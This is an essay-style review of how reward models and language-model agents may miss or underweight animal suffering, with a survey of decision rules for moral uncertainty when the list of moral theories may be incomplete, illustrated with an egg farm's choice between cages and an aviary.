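| Chicken | 3 | 57 | 97 |
| Pig | 4 | 45 | 97 |
| Shrimp | 3 | 23 | 96 |

The answers gave a shrimp almost full consideration or almost none, depending on which perspective the prompt named. A language model scored the answers, and Ghose and colleagues present the scores as a trial of their method, not as findings.

A model that is fluent in the vocabulary of animal welfare can appear to be concerned for animals. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) uses test items that separate the fluency from the concern. Each item has a question and two possible answers. One answer concludes in the animals' favour, while the other acknowledges the same concern but then, for example, accepts the trade-off or defers to the status quo. Because the answers share most of their welfare vocabulary, familiarity with the words gives a model little basis for choosing between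 them.

Representation still depends on the network's input. If an order form includes the word "cages", a language model can draw on what people have written about cages, which is information that a database of eggs and money doesn't contain. But this information only covers what is typical, so the model can't distinguish two aviaries with the same description when the hens in one of them are sick.

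### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers usually turn a language model into a reward model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, as *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) explains. Write h(A) for the list of numbers inside the network after it has read answer A. The reward is then

r(A) = w · h(A).

This is Abbeel and Ng's formula again, except that the network learned the features and no designer chose them.

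People compare pairs of answers to the same request. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, with e^r(A) as the score of answer A, and adjusts the weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If a rater picks A, one step of training changes the weights by

η × (1 − P) × [h(A) − h(B)],

where η is a small step size and P is the probability that the model had given to that choice.

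The weights therefore move only in directions in which the two answers differ. If the two plans in every pair the raters see are equally bad for the hens, the weight on suffering stays where it started. Developers normally train the rest of the network too, so the effective weight may drift, but no comparison pushes it in the right direction.

The problem is worse if suffering always rises with something the raters like. Suppose that in every pair, the plan with one more unit of output also brings one more unit of suffering, and the raters pick it 88% of the time. They might value output at 3 and suffering at −1, or output at 2 and suffering at 0. Training that starts from zero moves both weights equally at every step until each reaches 1. The resulting reward model predicts the 88% rate correctly, but its weight on suffering is positive, so when two plans have equal output, it gives the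 one with more suffering the higher score. The company's original system had no column for suffering, so it could not reward suffering directly.

Flexibility also removes a warning sign, because a large network can nearly always find some reward function that explains what people do.

### Reading out the weights

One advantage of a neural reward model over a short list is that an engineer can search it for something she has only just thought of. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites h as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary of features, many of which people can interpret. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* builds one into the reward model, so an engineer can trace each score to a few readable features. This method needs only ordinary comparison data.

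*SAFER* (2025) picks out the features whose activity differs most between the answers that raters chose and the ones they rejected. GPT-4o then rates each feature's relevance to safety, and the method keeps only those with the top rating.

A search like that finds what the raters rewarded or punished. It would miss hen suffering if the chosen and rejected plans never differed in how much the hens suffered, and in that case training would not have taught the model what weight to give suffering. The engineer would do better to look up suffering by name and check how it affects the score, but she can do that only if she has already thought of it.

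### Taking features from what people say

People can also just say what matters to them. A comparison carries at most one bit of information about a rater's values, as Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, point out, whereas "stay away from my laptop" rules out most of the room at once. Their method trains a neural reward for a robot arm that delivers a mug of coffee. The state is a list of 19 numbers describing the arm, the table, the laptop and a person. For each demonstration, a language model reads the accompanying instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers matter. During training, the method adds random noise to each unmarked number and penalises the reward for changing:

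penalty = Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with number j altered) − r(s)|,

where mⱼ is 1 if the language model marked number j and 0 if it did not.

The researchers simulated people with different combinations of likes and dislikes over five features, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug. Masked IRL performed up to 15% better than a method that only fed the instruction into the network, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. On a real robot arm, the movements it chose lost about 45% less reward than those chosen by the other method.

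With clear instructions, the language model never left out a number that mattered. When instructions were vague, such as "stay away", a language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path and guessed what the person was avoiding. Its guesses included the right instruction 76% of the time. This step made the marks more accurate overall because the model marked fewer irrelevant numbers, but it did not mark more of the relevant ones (91% before the step and 88% after). For a moral consideration, missing a relevant number is the more dangerous error, because the penalty trains the reward to ignore whatever the model failed to mark. Masked IRL also can only select from the 19 numbers it is given and cannot add new ones.

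*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a method that can add features. When someone tells a robot not to spill coffee on her laptop, a language model checks whether the current features cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. If the reason behind the complaint applies more widely, it then broadens the feature, for instance from laptops to all electronic devices. It also deletes features that seem irrelevant. Demonstrations set the weights in the usual way.

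In seven simulated navigation tasks, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. The lowest score was 0.59 for a method that could only add features, and 0.43 for one that started with an exhaustive list and deleted items from it. Twelve people then typed corrections to a simulated arm and rated FLEX significantly better than either method at understanding what they meant. But the researchers had told them which preference to convey, so the study doesn't show whether people mention what matters to them without prompting.

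On the egg farm, a manager could say "this is cruel to the hens" and the system would gain a suffering feature, if its records contained something to compute it from. The broadening step might extend the feature to the ducks in the next shed. But FLEX takes only the feature from what the manager says, not its weight, so it ignores the difference between "stay away" and "stay even further away". It also relies on the language model's common sense, which, according to the paper, "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences. Concern for the insect larvae in the hens' feed is unusual enough that the model might delete it.

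### When do a model's features cover a person's?

Raters sometimes misjudge what they see. In an early experiment, people watching a video praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) work out when a learner could recover a person's values despite such mistakes, without anyone listing the features that person cares about.

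They assume that she values an outcome x at R · λ(x), where λ(x) lists how strongly each of her features is present and R lists how much she cares about each. But she rates an observation o by the features she believes are present, ε(o), so her rating is R · ε(o). The learner uses a large pretrained network with its own features. The network's description of the outcome is a(x), and its reconstruction of what she believes, in the same terms, is b(o).

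The network's features cover hers if a single linear translation Ψ satisfies

Ψa(x) = λ(x) for every outcome, and Ψb(o) = ε(o) for every observation.

In that case R · λ(x) = R · Ψa(x) = (ΨᵀR) · a(x), so the weights ΨᵀR on the network's own features reproduce her values exactly, and also reproduce her ratings. For the argument to hold, Ψ only has to exist; nobody has to find it.

Lang and Forré think that a capable enough network would describe outcomes well enough, since sparse autoencoders already map networks' internal representations linearly to concepts that people recognise. They are much less sure about reconstructing the human evaluator's beliefs. They suggest prompting the network to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. A prompted network might imitate the evaluator's answers while its internal features still represented what she had missed.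 Their paper is theoretical and leaves testing these ideas to future experiments.

Coverage guarantees that the right weights exist, but the evaluator's ratings may not be enough to identify them. They can be enough only if she at least sometimes notices every bad feature that can occur. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a reviewer rates four blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Her ratings are then equally consistent with her real reward function and with one that adds reward for security flaws. The ambiguity disappears if she also rates a block in which she spots a flaw, even though she still misses the first one.

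Suppose a rater of hen barns values each unit of output at 1 and each unit of suffering at −2. She reads a report on a barn with an output of 9 and rates it 9, because the report omits the barn's 5 units of suffering. She then watches film of a second barn with an output of 10, notices its 5 units of suffering and rates it 0. If a learner is given what she noticed each time, it recovers both weights and values the first barn at 9 − 10 = −1. If it is instead built to treat her as having noticed everything, it can fit her ratings only with weights of −9 on output and +18 on suffering.

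The theory helps with raters who fail to see suffering, not with those who see it and don't mind.

### What models do when animals are at stake

*What do large language models say about animals?* (Kanepajs et al., 2025) studied the risk of harm to animals from models' answers to questions. According to Jotautaitė and colleagues, some of the questions came from Reddit and others were synthetic. Jotautaitė and colleagues also looked at generated text, asking four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. The models went along with the phrase 59% of the time on average for pigs, cows and chickens, but objected 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. A model that objects to slaughtering dogs already has most of what it would need to object to slaughtering pigs.

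The weight also varies with what a question mentions. Seven models had to say whether a human or a chimpanzee should receive life-saving medicine. Every model chose the midpoint of the scale when the two were described as having the same mental capacities, and five favoured the chimpanzee when it had greater capacities. People favoured the human in every case. Yet in the sinking-boat dilemmas, which didn't mention capacities, the same models nearly always favoured humans. Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that mentioning a trait may be enough to make models give it weight, whether or not it matters morally.

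Companies increasingly let models act as well as answer. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave ten models booking tools and requests from enthusiastic customers who never mentioned animal welfare. Each request came with six to eight options, at least one of which exploited animals, and the researchers made a harmful option the closest match to the request. For example, a customer who wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville could go to a bullfight or a flamenco show. The researchers varied the prices, ratings and order of the options, and scored 156 runs for each model.

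Random booking would have avoided harm 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did significantly worse, down to 19% for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. The system prompt, which contains a company's standing instructions to the model, had described the business as a neutral booking service. The researchers then changed the description to a travel firm that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" a trip touches. Every model improved, by 17 to 77 percentage points and 48 on average. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%, but GPT-4.1 reached only 54%.

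The random benchmark is harsh, because an agent that simply matched options to requests would score below it without having any attitude to animals. Nobody has measured what human travel agents would book. Part of the improvement may also come from models just following the prompt. But the new prompt named no activity to avoid, so a model could follow it only if it could already identify which bookings were bad for animals.

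These were leading models in July 2026, and developers have released newer ones since. *HarvestBench* (September 2026) measures whether agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. A test like this comes closer to measuring how much weight an agent gives to avoiding those deaths, because the agent has to make a sacrifice.

### Does an added weight last?

Developers can try to train the missing weight into a model. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied midtraining, which normally comes between a model's general training and its training as an assistant. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 2,500 synthetic documents that linked concern for animals with good results, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then received ordinary instruction training unrelated to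 animals.

The researchers tested them on ANIMA, a set of 26 questions about situations that affect animals. A language model scores each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it offers less harmful alternatives.

| Unrelated training examples | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

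The documents' advantage shrank from 36 points to 6, and then to half a point, which is not statistically significant.

The comparison was unequal because the first copy learned from 5.12 million words and word fragments about compassion and the second from 0.19 million, about 27 times fewer. The result also comes from one small model, and nobody has checked the marking against human experts. Unrelated training raised the second copy's score by 11 points (last row of the table), though ordinary instructions seem unlikely to have taught it compassion. In a separate experiment, general instruction training raised a base model's score from 10% to between 17% and 20%, so ANIMA probably measures skill at answering questions as well as concern for animals.

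The documents presented animal welfare as a way to make institutions more efficient and innovative, and never stated that anyone ought to care about animals. A model that learned this might still choose cages for hens when cages are cheaper, which is when a weight on suffering would make a difference. More encouragingly, training on the animal documents also raised scores for compassion towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, and that gain persisted after later instruction training.

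Other evidence on persistence is mixed. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that Tice and colleagues found that such effects survived later training. They suggest that the order of training may matter, because Tice and colleagues started with models that had not yet been trained as assistants. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that the loss depends on the subject of the later training. In one example, a model further trained on programming still described the ethical trade-offs of culling feral horses, but did not argue against the cull. When asked for sandwich ideas, it suggested two with meat and one without, and made no moral comment.

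Training for an unrelated purpose can also shift how a model represents animals. Developers discourage chatbots from claiming to be conscious, and *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* reports that, as a side effect, three small open models attributed less of a mind to animals than people do. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models averaged 4.04 and people averaged 6.25. When the researchers removed the internal direction that encodes safety training, the models' average rose to 5.59. Their ratings of human minds did not change significantly. A reward model built on such a network could underestimate how much animals suffer, even if it gave their suffering full weight.

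### From missing features to missing weights

For caged hens, the problem is now mostly missing weights rather than missing features. That is progress, because a weight is easier to find and change. An engineer can question a language model about hens, check how suffering affects a reward model's scores, or add a sentence to a system prompt or to the document that sets out a company's values for its models. None of this was possible when the system had only two columns, for eggs and money. Somebody still has to decide what the weight should be, and comparisons from raters who are indifferent to hens will keep pushing it towards zero.

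The weight that models already give to animal welfare seems to follow public attention. Brazilek and colleagues used internet searches, news articles and Wikipedia to estimate what share of the public discussion of each activity concerned animal welfare. Across the 13 activities they tested, models tended to avoid an activity more often when that share was higher (a rank correlation of 0.58). The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. The total amount of discussion about welfare predicted their choices less well, perhaps because people write a lot about welfare at Orlando's marine parks but even more about visiting them for a day out.

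Thirteen activities are too few to be sure of this. If the pattern holds, language models will help least with the considerations that people neglect most. The test covered only activities involving mammals or birds, and the researchers left fish, octopuses and insects for later work. A harm that nobody has written about would have no weight in a language model, which might also lack a feature for it.

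## How should one decide when the list of moral theories may be incomplete?

A designer can admit that there are probably harms nobody has thought of, and set aside some probability for them. But the standard rule among philosophers of moral uncertainty for acting on several moral theories at once needs a score from each theory, and nobody can say how an unstated theory would score an option.

### Averaging over moral theories

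MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend averaging. The choiceworthiness of an option, on a given theory, is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. The expected choiceworthiness of an option a is

EC(a) = p₁ × CW₁(a) + p₂ × CW₂(a) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(a),

where pᵢ is the decision-maker's credence in theory i and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of a on that theory. When the scores are on a common scale, she should choose the option with the highest total.

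MacAskill and colleagues' main argument is that moral uncertainty should work like any other kind. A moral theory can be assigned a probability even if it is either necessarily true or necessarily false. The digits of π are necessary too, yet someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is a 7. MacAskill and colleagues also imagine Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons, and she can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If factual and moral doubts called for different rules, Sophie might have to work out which kind she had before she could decide, which seems bizarre.

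The analogy also requires a complete list of theories, because people normally calculate expected values for factual questions using a list of possibilities that covers everything, so that the probabilities add up to one. MacAskill and colleagues require the list of options to be exhaustive, but they describe the theories only as a set in which the decision-maker has credence. If those credences add up to 0.9, the formula is missing a term for the remaining 0.1.

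Even a complete list of moral theories might not settle how to decide. Côté (2023) argues in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on minimal definitions of a moral theory, and that any rule for deciding under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results. If he is right, a flaw in one rule does not by itself show that a rival is better.

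### The missing tenth

Suppose the egg company's directors take two moral theories seriously. Theory A counts only people's interests, and theory B counts hens' interests as well. The scores are invented.

| Theory | Credence | Cages | Aviary | Effect on the cages' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | +2.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 5 | −0.3 |
| Theories nobody has stated | 0.1 | ? | ? | ? |

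The stated theories contribute 7.2 points to cages and 5.1 to the aviary, a lead of 2.1. To reverse the choice, the aviary would have to score more than 2.1/0.1 = 21 points higher than cages on average under the unstated theories, which is over five times the largest gap on either stated theory. The required gap depends heavily on the size of the reserve. If theory A keeps twice the credence of theory B, the gap is 231 points with a reserve of 1% and 5.4 points with a reserve of 30%.

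A smaller omission can change the decision if the missing consideration belongs to a theory already on the list. Suppose the scores for theory B left out the boredom of caged hens. Theory B has three times the credence of the reserve, so its gap only has to rise from 1 point to more than 8 for the aviary to win. Reserving a tenth of the credence for unknown theories does not correct this kind of mistake.

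### Can anyone have a credence in "everything else"?

The last row of the table is a catch-all for whatever the other rows leave out. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can sensibly use a catch-all that covers every other possibility, because knowing what is left over requires grasping the whole space of possibilities. They accept a more modest version that covers only what a person suspects they have missed. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends catch-alls and argues that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to new possibilities, because thinking of one amounts to drawing a finer distinction than before.

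The modest version is enough for the egg company, and the size of the reserve can vary with the decision. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people can learn from experience to recognize when they are likely to have missed something, such as when an action is unprecedented or a situation is unusually complex. A company should therefore keep a larger reserve when it starts farming a billion insect larvae than when it repaints a barn.

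Steele and Stefánsson also show how a catch-all can make caution consistent. A policy-maker is considering injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. She would prefer to do it in every scenario she can describe, but overall she prefers not to. If her preferences are coherent, she must expect the outcomes she can't describe to be bad enough to outweigh the rest. Similarly, a director who accepts the table but refuses to buy cages must think that the unstated theories favour the aviary by more than 21 points on average. This makes her refusal consistent but doesn't justify it, because she can't give the 21 points as her reason if her refusal is the only evidence for them.

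### Putting a value on the remainder

The simplest approach is to ignore the remainder and rescale. Dividing by 0.9 gives theory A a credence of two-thirds and theory B a credence of one-third, and the cages' lead becomes 2.33. This stops vague worries from overriding reasons that people can state and check. But rescaling is not entirely neutral, because it gives the same result as assuming that the unstated theories favour cages by 2.33 points on average. If theories A and B both neglect some class of beings, rescaling in effect assumes that the missing theories neglect it too.

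The directors could instead assume that the unstated theories are as likely to favour one plan as the other, so that their effects cancel. The lead is then 2.1 and the company still buys cages. Someone who has no idea what the missing theories are has no obvious reason to expect them to lean either way. But the directors have some reason to expect them to lean against cages, because people overlook a consideration more easily when the beings it concerns can't complain, and the choice of barn affects hens far more than it affects anyone who can.

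Even an evenly balanced reserve matters if the company can wait. Suppose half of the reserve is on theories that favour the aviary by 50 points and half is on theories that favour cages by 50, so the average effect is zero. There is still a 5% chance that the aviary is better by 50 points. Suppose that, if it is, there is a 10% chance that someone will discover this within a year and convince the company. Keeping the choice open for that year is then worth 0.05 × 0.1 × 50 = 0.25 points. The company should accept a delay that loses less than 0.25 points, even though the reserve gives it no reason to prefer one barn to the other.

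Past moral discoveries might indicate which option the unlisted theories would favour. Williams, a philosopher who writes about moral catastrophes, owns a family handbell with a note saying that it called slaves to meals before the Civil War, and he wonders what else he has inherited from the same source. If earlier generations took part in great wrongs that seemed normal to them, ours may be doing so too. Suppose an analyst concludes from such cases that half of the reserve should go to theories that rate the barns equally, 40% to theories that favour the aviary by 30 points and 10% to theories that favour cages by 30. The average is 9 points for the aviary, so cages still win. If the gaps are 100 points, the average is 30 and the aviary wins.

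The historical record is more useful for estimating the direction than the size, since nobody in the past scored theories on this scale. It also contains only considerations that people eventually noticed, and we count them as discoveries because we judge them by today's standards. Still, of these approaches, only the historical record gives the directors any reason to lean towards the hens.

An analyst who finds all these figures arbitrary could give a range. If the unstated theories might favour either plan by up to 50 points on average, the cages' lead is between −2.9 and 7.1. This range describes the directors' ignorance more accurately than a single number does. MacAskill and colleagues say that people with imprecise credences in moral theories should use whatever rule suits imprecise probabilities about facts. One possible rule ranks a plan higher only if it scores higher at every point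 in the range. Here that rule ranks neither barn above the other, although the company must still build one.

If the range has no limits, the rule never ranks anything. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar problem. Someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism, the theory that one should produce as much well-being as possible, and gives 0.01% credence to a view on which there is no fact about how one person's well-being compares with another's. She can save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. One way of filling in the missing comparison makes preventing the headache worth a trillion times as much as saving the lives. If she requires the better option to come out ahead on every way of filling it in, she can't conclude that saving the lives is better.

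Their solution is to rescale the scores of theories that can't be compared, so that each theory's scores have the same variance, a measure of spread, across the options. Applied to all the theories about the barns, this would limit the influence of the unstated theories without anyone having to know what they are. With only two options, equal variance means an equal gap, so each theory counts only in proportion to its credence. Theory A's credence of 0.6 outweighs the 0.4 held by all the other theories together, and if theory A keeps twice the credence of theory B, the unstated theories can change the choice only when their combined credence is above a quarter. However, a theory on which the barns are an atrocity would then count for no more than a theory with the same credence on which they are a minor nuisance.

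### When somebody states a missing theory

Suppose a philosopher now states theory C, on which keeping a hen in a cage wrongs the hen even if it doesn't suffer. Theory C gives cages 0 points and the aviary 40. If the directors move 0.06 of their 0.1 reserve to theory C, the aviary's total rises by 2.4 points, which puts it ahead by 0.3. The directors still have 0.04 in reserve.

Becoming aware of a new possibility in this way is called awareness growth. The economists Karni and Vierø have defended a rule for it called reverse Bayesianism. Let P be a person's credences before the change and P⁺ her credences afterwards. For any two incompatible claims A and B that both had some probability before,

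P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

Theory A was twice as probable as theory B, so it should remain twice as probable after theory C is added. A company that had reserved no credence for unknown theories would start with credences of two-thirds in A and one-third in B. To give C a credence of 0.1, it would reduce the other two to 0.6 and 0.3.

Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule. In one of their counterexamples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your birthday party, which hadn't occurred to you. You now reasonably think an affair is less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, so the ratio has changed.

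The same thing can happen with moral theories. Suppose the directors trust theory A mainly because most people eat eggs from caged hens without feeling guilty. Then someone suggests that people feel no guilt because they have never seen inside a barn. If the directors hadn't thought of this explanation, it should lower their confidence in theory A relative to theory B, even though it isn't a moral theory itself.

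A defender of the rule could split the change into two steps, in which the ratios stay fixed while awareness grows and ordinary learning follows. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing prompts the second step. They accept that the rule may hold in the narrower settings its defenders had in mind, such as a choice between mutually inconsistent scientific theories. Complete moral theories are also mutually inconsistent, so the rule may often be a fair approximation for them. But it doesn't determine how much credence theory C should get, and it gives no guidance before someone has stated that theory.

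### Unconceived alternatives in science and ethics

P. Kyle Stanford's argument about science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) suggests that the reserve should be large. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats all the rivals they have considered. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, explains that this is eliminative inference. It is reliable only if the theories considered are likely to include the true one.

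Stanford argues from history that scientists' lists of candidate theories are usually incomplete. As *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) describes the claim, scientists who choose one theory over less promising ones also fail to conceive of valid alternatives that scientists will accept later. Today's scientists are probably in the same position, so Stanford recommends withholding belief from even the best fundamental theories.

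Moral philosophers also argue by elimination, defending a theory on the grounds that its known rivals have worse implications, and none of them can claim to have considered every rival. That part of the argument carries over to ethics, but the historical part is harder to transfer. When physicists replaced Newton's theory of gravity, observations showed where it had failed. In ethics, much of the evidence is people's considered judgments, so anyone who calls a change of moral opinion a discovery is already assuming that the later opinion is better.

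Many people who did wrong in the past knew the arguments against what they were doing. Plenty of slaveholders, for example, had heard the case against slavery and rejected it. Such cases are a reason to distrust theories that suit one's own interests, which for the egg company means lowering its credence in theory A. They don't justify moving that credence to theories that nobody has stated.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, defends scientific realism against Stanford's argument, which he analyses as a combination of two older arguments, that the data can fit more than one theory and that scientists have often accepted theories that turned out to be false. Realists commonly reply to the second that the discarded theories were partly right and that their successful parts survived. A similar reply about morality would be that any future moral theory will probably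 still count pain as bad. If so, the unstated theories would agree with the stated ones on many points, and a large reserve would matter less.

A physicist can follow Stanford's practical advice by withholding belief from a theory while still using it to make predictions. That advice doesn't help the egg company decide how to house its hens, which it must do even if it withholds belief from every moral theory.

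### Extreme stakes

Once the directors admit unknown theories, a few extreme ones can determine the result. A one-in-a-million credence in a theory that favours the aviary by a billion points adds 1,000 points to the aviary's side, while cages lead by 2.1 points on everything the directors can state. Someone else could imagine an equally extreme theory that favours cages, so the result would depend on who imagined the more extreme theory.

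This is the problem of fanaticism, and it affects stated theories too. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain of utilitarianism, which recommends lying, but has a small credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Averaging over the theories implies that he shouldn't lie, however small that credence is. In real life, Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so averaging can't choose between them.

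Doug could prevent absolutism from swamping the other theories by giving it a credence of zero. MacAskill and colleagues think that would be a mistake, because he can imagine evidence in its favour, such as all the philosophers he respects coming to accept it. Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, since nobody should be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven. Whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. They add that an absolutist theory may only rank options, without implying how much better one is than another. If it is treated as a ranking, it can't swamp the other theories.

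That reply is much less useful for the reserve, because nobody knows whether the unstated theories assign amounts. The directors could cap how far those theories can favour the aviary. With a cap of 20 points, a 10% reserve adds at most 2 points and cages win, but with a cap of 40 it adds at most 4 and could reverse the choice. The cap then replaces the unknown scores, and the directors need a reason for choosing 20 or 40.

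### Would another rule do better?

Instead of averaging, the directors could act on the theory they find most probable, a rule called My Favourite Theory. They would then follow theory A and buy cages, whatever extreme possibilities the reserve contained. But what the rule recommends depends on how people count theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with a 2% credence in utilitarianism and a 1% credence in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. The rule recommends an option that utilitarianism permits but all 98 versions forbid. Happier Lives Institute raises a similar objection. If there are very many unstated theories, the favourite among the stated ones may likewise be almost certainly false.

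My Favourite Theory also rules out compromises. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan is evenly split on whether chimpanzees' welfare matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and a third is slightly wrong on both. The third looks sensible, but My Favourite Theory excludes it because neither view permits it.

A cautious decision-maker might judge each option by its worst score on any theory, a rule known as maximin. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, show why this makes fanaticism worse. Their example is a firefighting robot that can help in only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one person, who will die without help. The left-hand room has a 50% chance of containing four people. These are the scores:

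| Theory | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |

Deontology here treats saving someone in plain danger as a near-absolute duty. The averages are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right because of a theory with a credence of only 1%. Under maximin it would go right even if that credence were one in a billion. Maximin is useless if some credence is reserved for unstated theories, because an unknown theory might give either room an arbitrarily low score.

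Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. One discards the most extreme scores before averaging. The other uses the weighted median, the score with half of the total credence on either side. The median is −1 for the left room and −2 for the right room, so the robot goes left. They prove that choosing the option with the highest median is never fanatical.

In the barn example, theory A has more than half of the credence, so the medians are 10 for cages and 6 for the aviary, whatever the unstated theories are. Using medians protects the company from wild speculation, but the company would also disregard a correct theory, held with 10% credence, on which cages were an atrocity.

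In a moral parliament, an idea associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. Delegates for a theory with low credence can win concessions on what matters most to that theory but can't dictate every decision. Delegates for unstated theories would have no instructions about barns. They could still sensibly trade their votes for research into ethics and for avoiding irreversible steps, since most theories would benefit from being discovered in time. The Happier Lives Institute discusses a person who divides her donations between two theories. Similarly, a donor could keep a tenth of her money in reserve until someone worked out what it should support.

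### Agents trained on a fixed list

Researchers have built some of these rules into AI agents. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, start by using expected choiceworthiness as the agent's reward function, with credences set by the designer rather than learned. Since theories may not share a scale, they also tried two kinds of voting. In Nash voting, a sub-agent represents each theory and chooses how to use a fixed budget of votes. Variance voting rescales each theory's long-run values to the same average spread and then weights them by credence, which leaves no room for tactical voting.

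They tested the agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one. Their utilitarianism counts all harms, and their deontology counts only harms that the agent causes. With a single decision, the agent using Nash voting always followed the theory with the higher credence, however many people were on the track. The agent using variance voting diverted the trolley more readily as the number of people rose. In a version with a compromise option, the agent using variance voting sometimes chose it, while the agent using Nash voting essentially never did.

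Variance voting has a different weakness. An incomplete list of options can distort its decisions even when the missing option would be rejected under every theory. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that is by far the worst under both theories. The agent never took it, but its presence made the agent less willing to divert the trolley. Doomsday scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so rescaling shrinks the differences between utilitarianism's other scores much more. In a one-off decision with five people on the track, with scores rescaled over only the available actions, the agent diverts the trolley only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50% without the doomsday action and above about 89% with it.

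If designers train the agent under many different credences, they can later change the credences without retraining it. But the list of theories stays fixed, and Ecoffet and Lehman leave the question of how an agent might derive new ones to future work. A placeholder for unknown theories would not help, because if it scored every action equally, its variance would be zero and it would have no effect on the vote.

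In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained three language models, one each on examples of utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and averaged their outputs. They weighted the three equally because a survey had found roughly equal support for each theory among philosophers. Utilitarianism is supposed to count the well-being of every sentient being an action affects. But as Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge, the crowdworkers who produced the utilitarian examples rated only the well-being of the person described in each sentence. A third of the system's weight therefore goes to a version of utilitarianism whose training ratings leave out other affected beings, such as hens.

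## Does staying close to the status quo protect what was left out?

Staying close to the status quo protects a forgotten value only if the present world serves it well. The approach is attractive because an agent that changes little doesn't need to know how unstated moral theories would score its actions. But on the egg farm, the same caution that prevents worse cages can also prevent a move to aviaries.

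Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have already optimised the places they live in for what they want, so a machine can learn something about their values from how they have left things. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) illustrates this with a house of cards. Someone who finds one in a room will move carefully, even if they have never seen one before, because somebody must have cared enough to build it.

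Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use this idea to define a catastrophe. The baseline value V∅ is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is what they would get from a simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a random rearrangement of the world. For a number η between 0 and 1, an agent's performance V is η-catastrophic if

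V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

In their small grid world, the baseline value V∅ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so a performance of 3.9 or below is catastrophic to degree 0.5. About 4.1 of the baseline value comes from the state people have already reached, and 3.7 from improvements they would go on to make. An agent that froze the world in that state would lose those improvements.

The definition measures value by the designer's preferences. Marklund and colleagues expect V∅ to exceed V⊥ in realistic cases and describe exceptions as contrived. But if we measure value only by hen suffering, the order reverses, because the present world contains a great many suffering hens and a random rearrangement of matter would contain none.

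### Distrusting a reward in unfamiliar places

A machine can stay near the status quo by avoiding situations its designers never considered. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She forgets that it might meet lava. Their method treats the reward she wrote as evidence about what she wants instead of a definition of it. If w̃ is the list of weights she wrote, the probability that her true weights are w is

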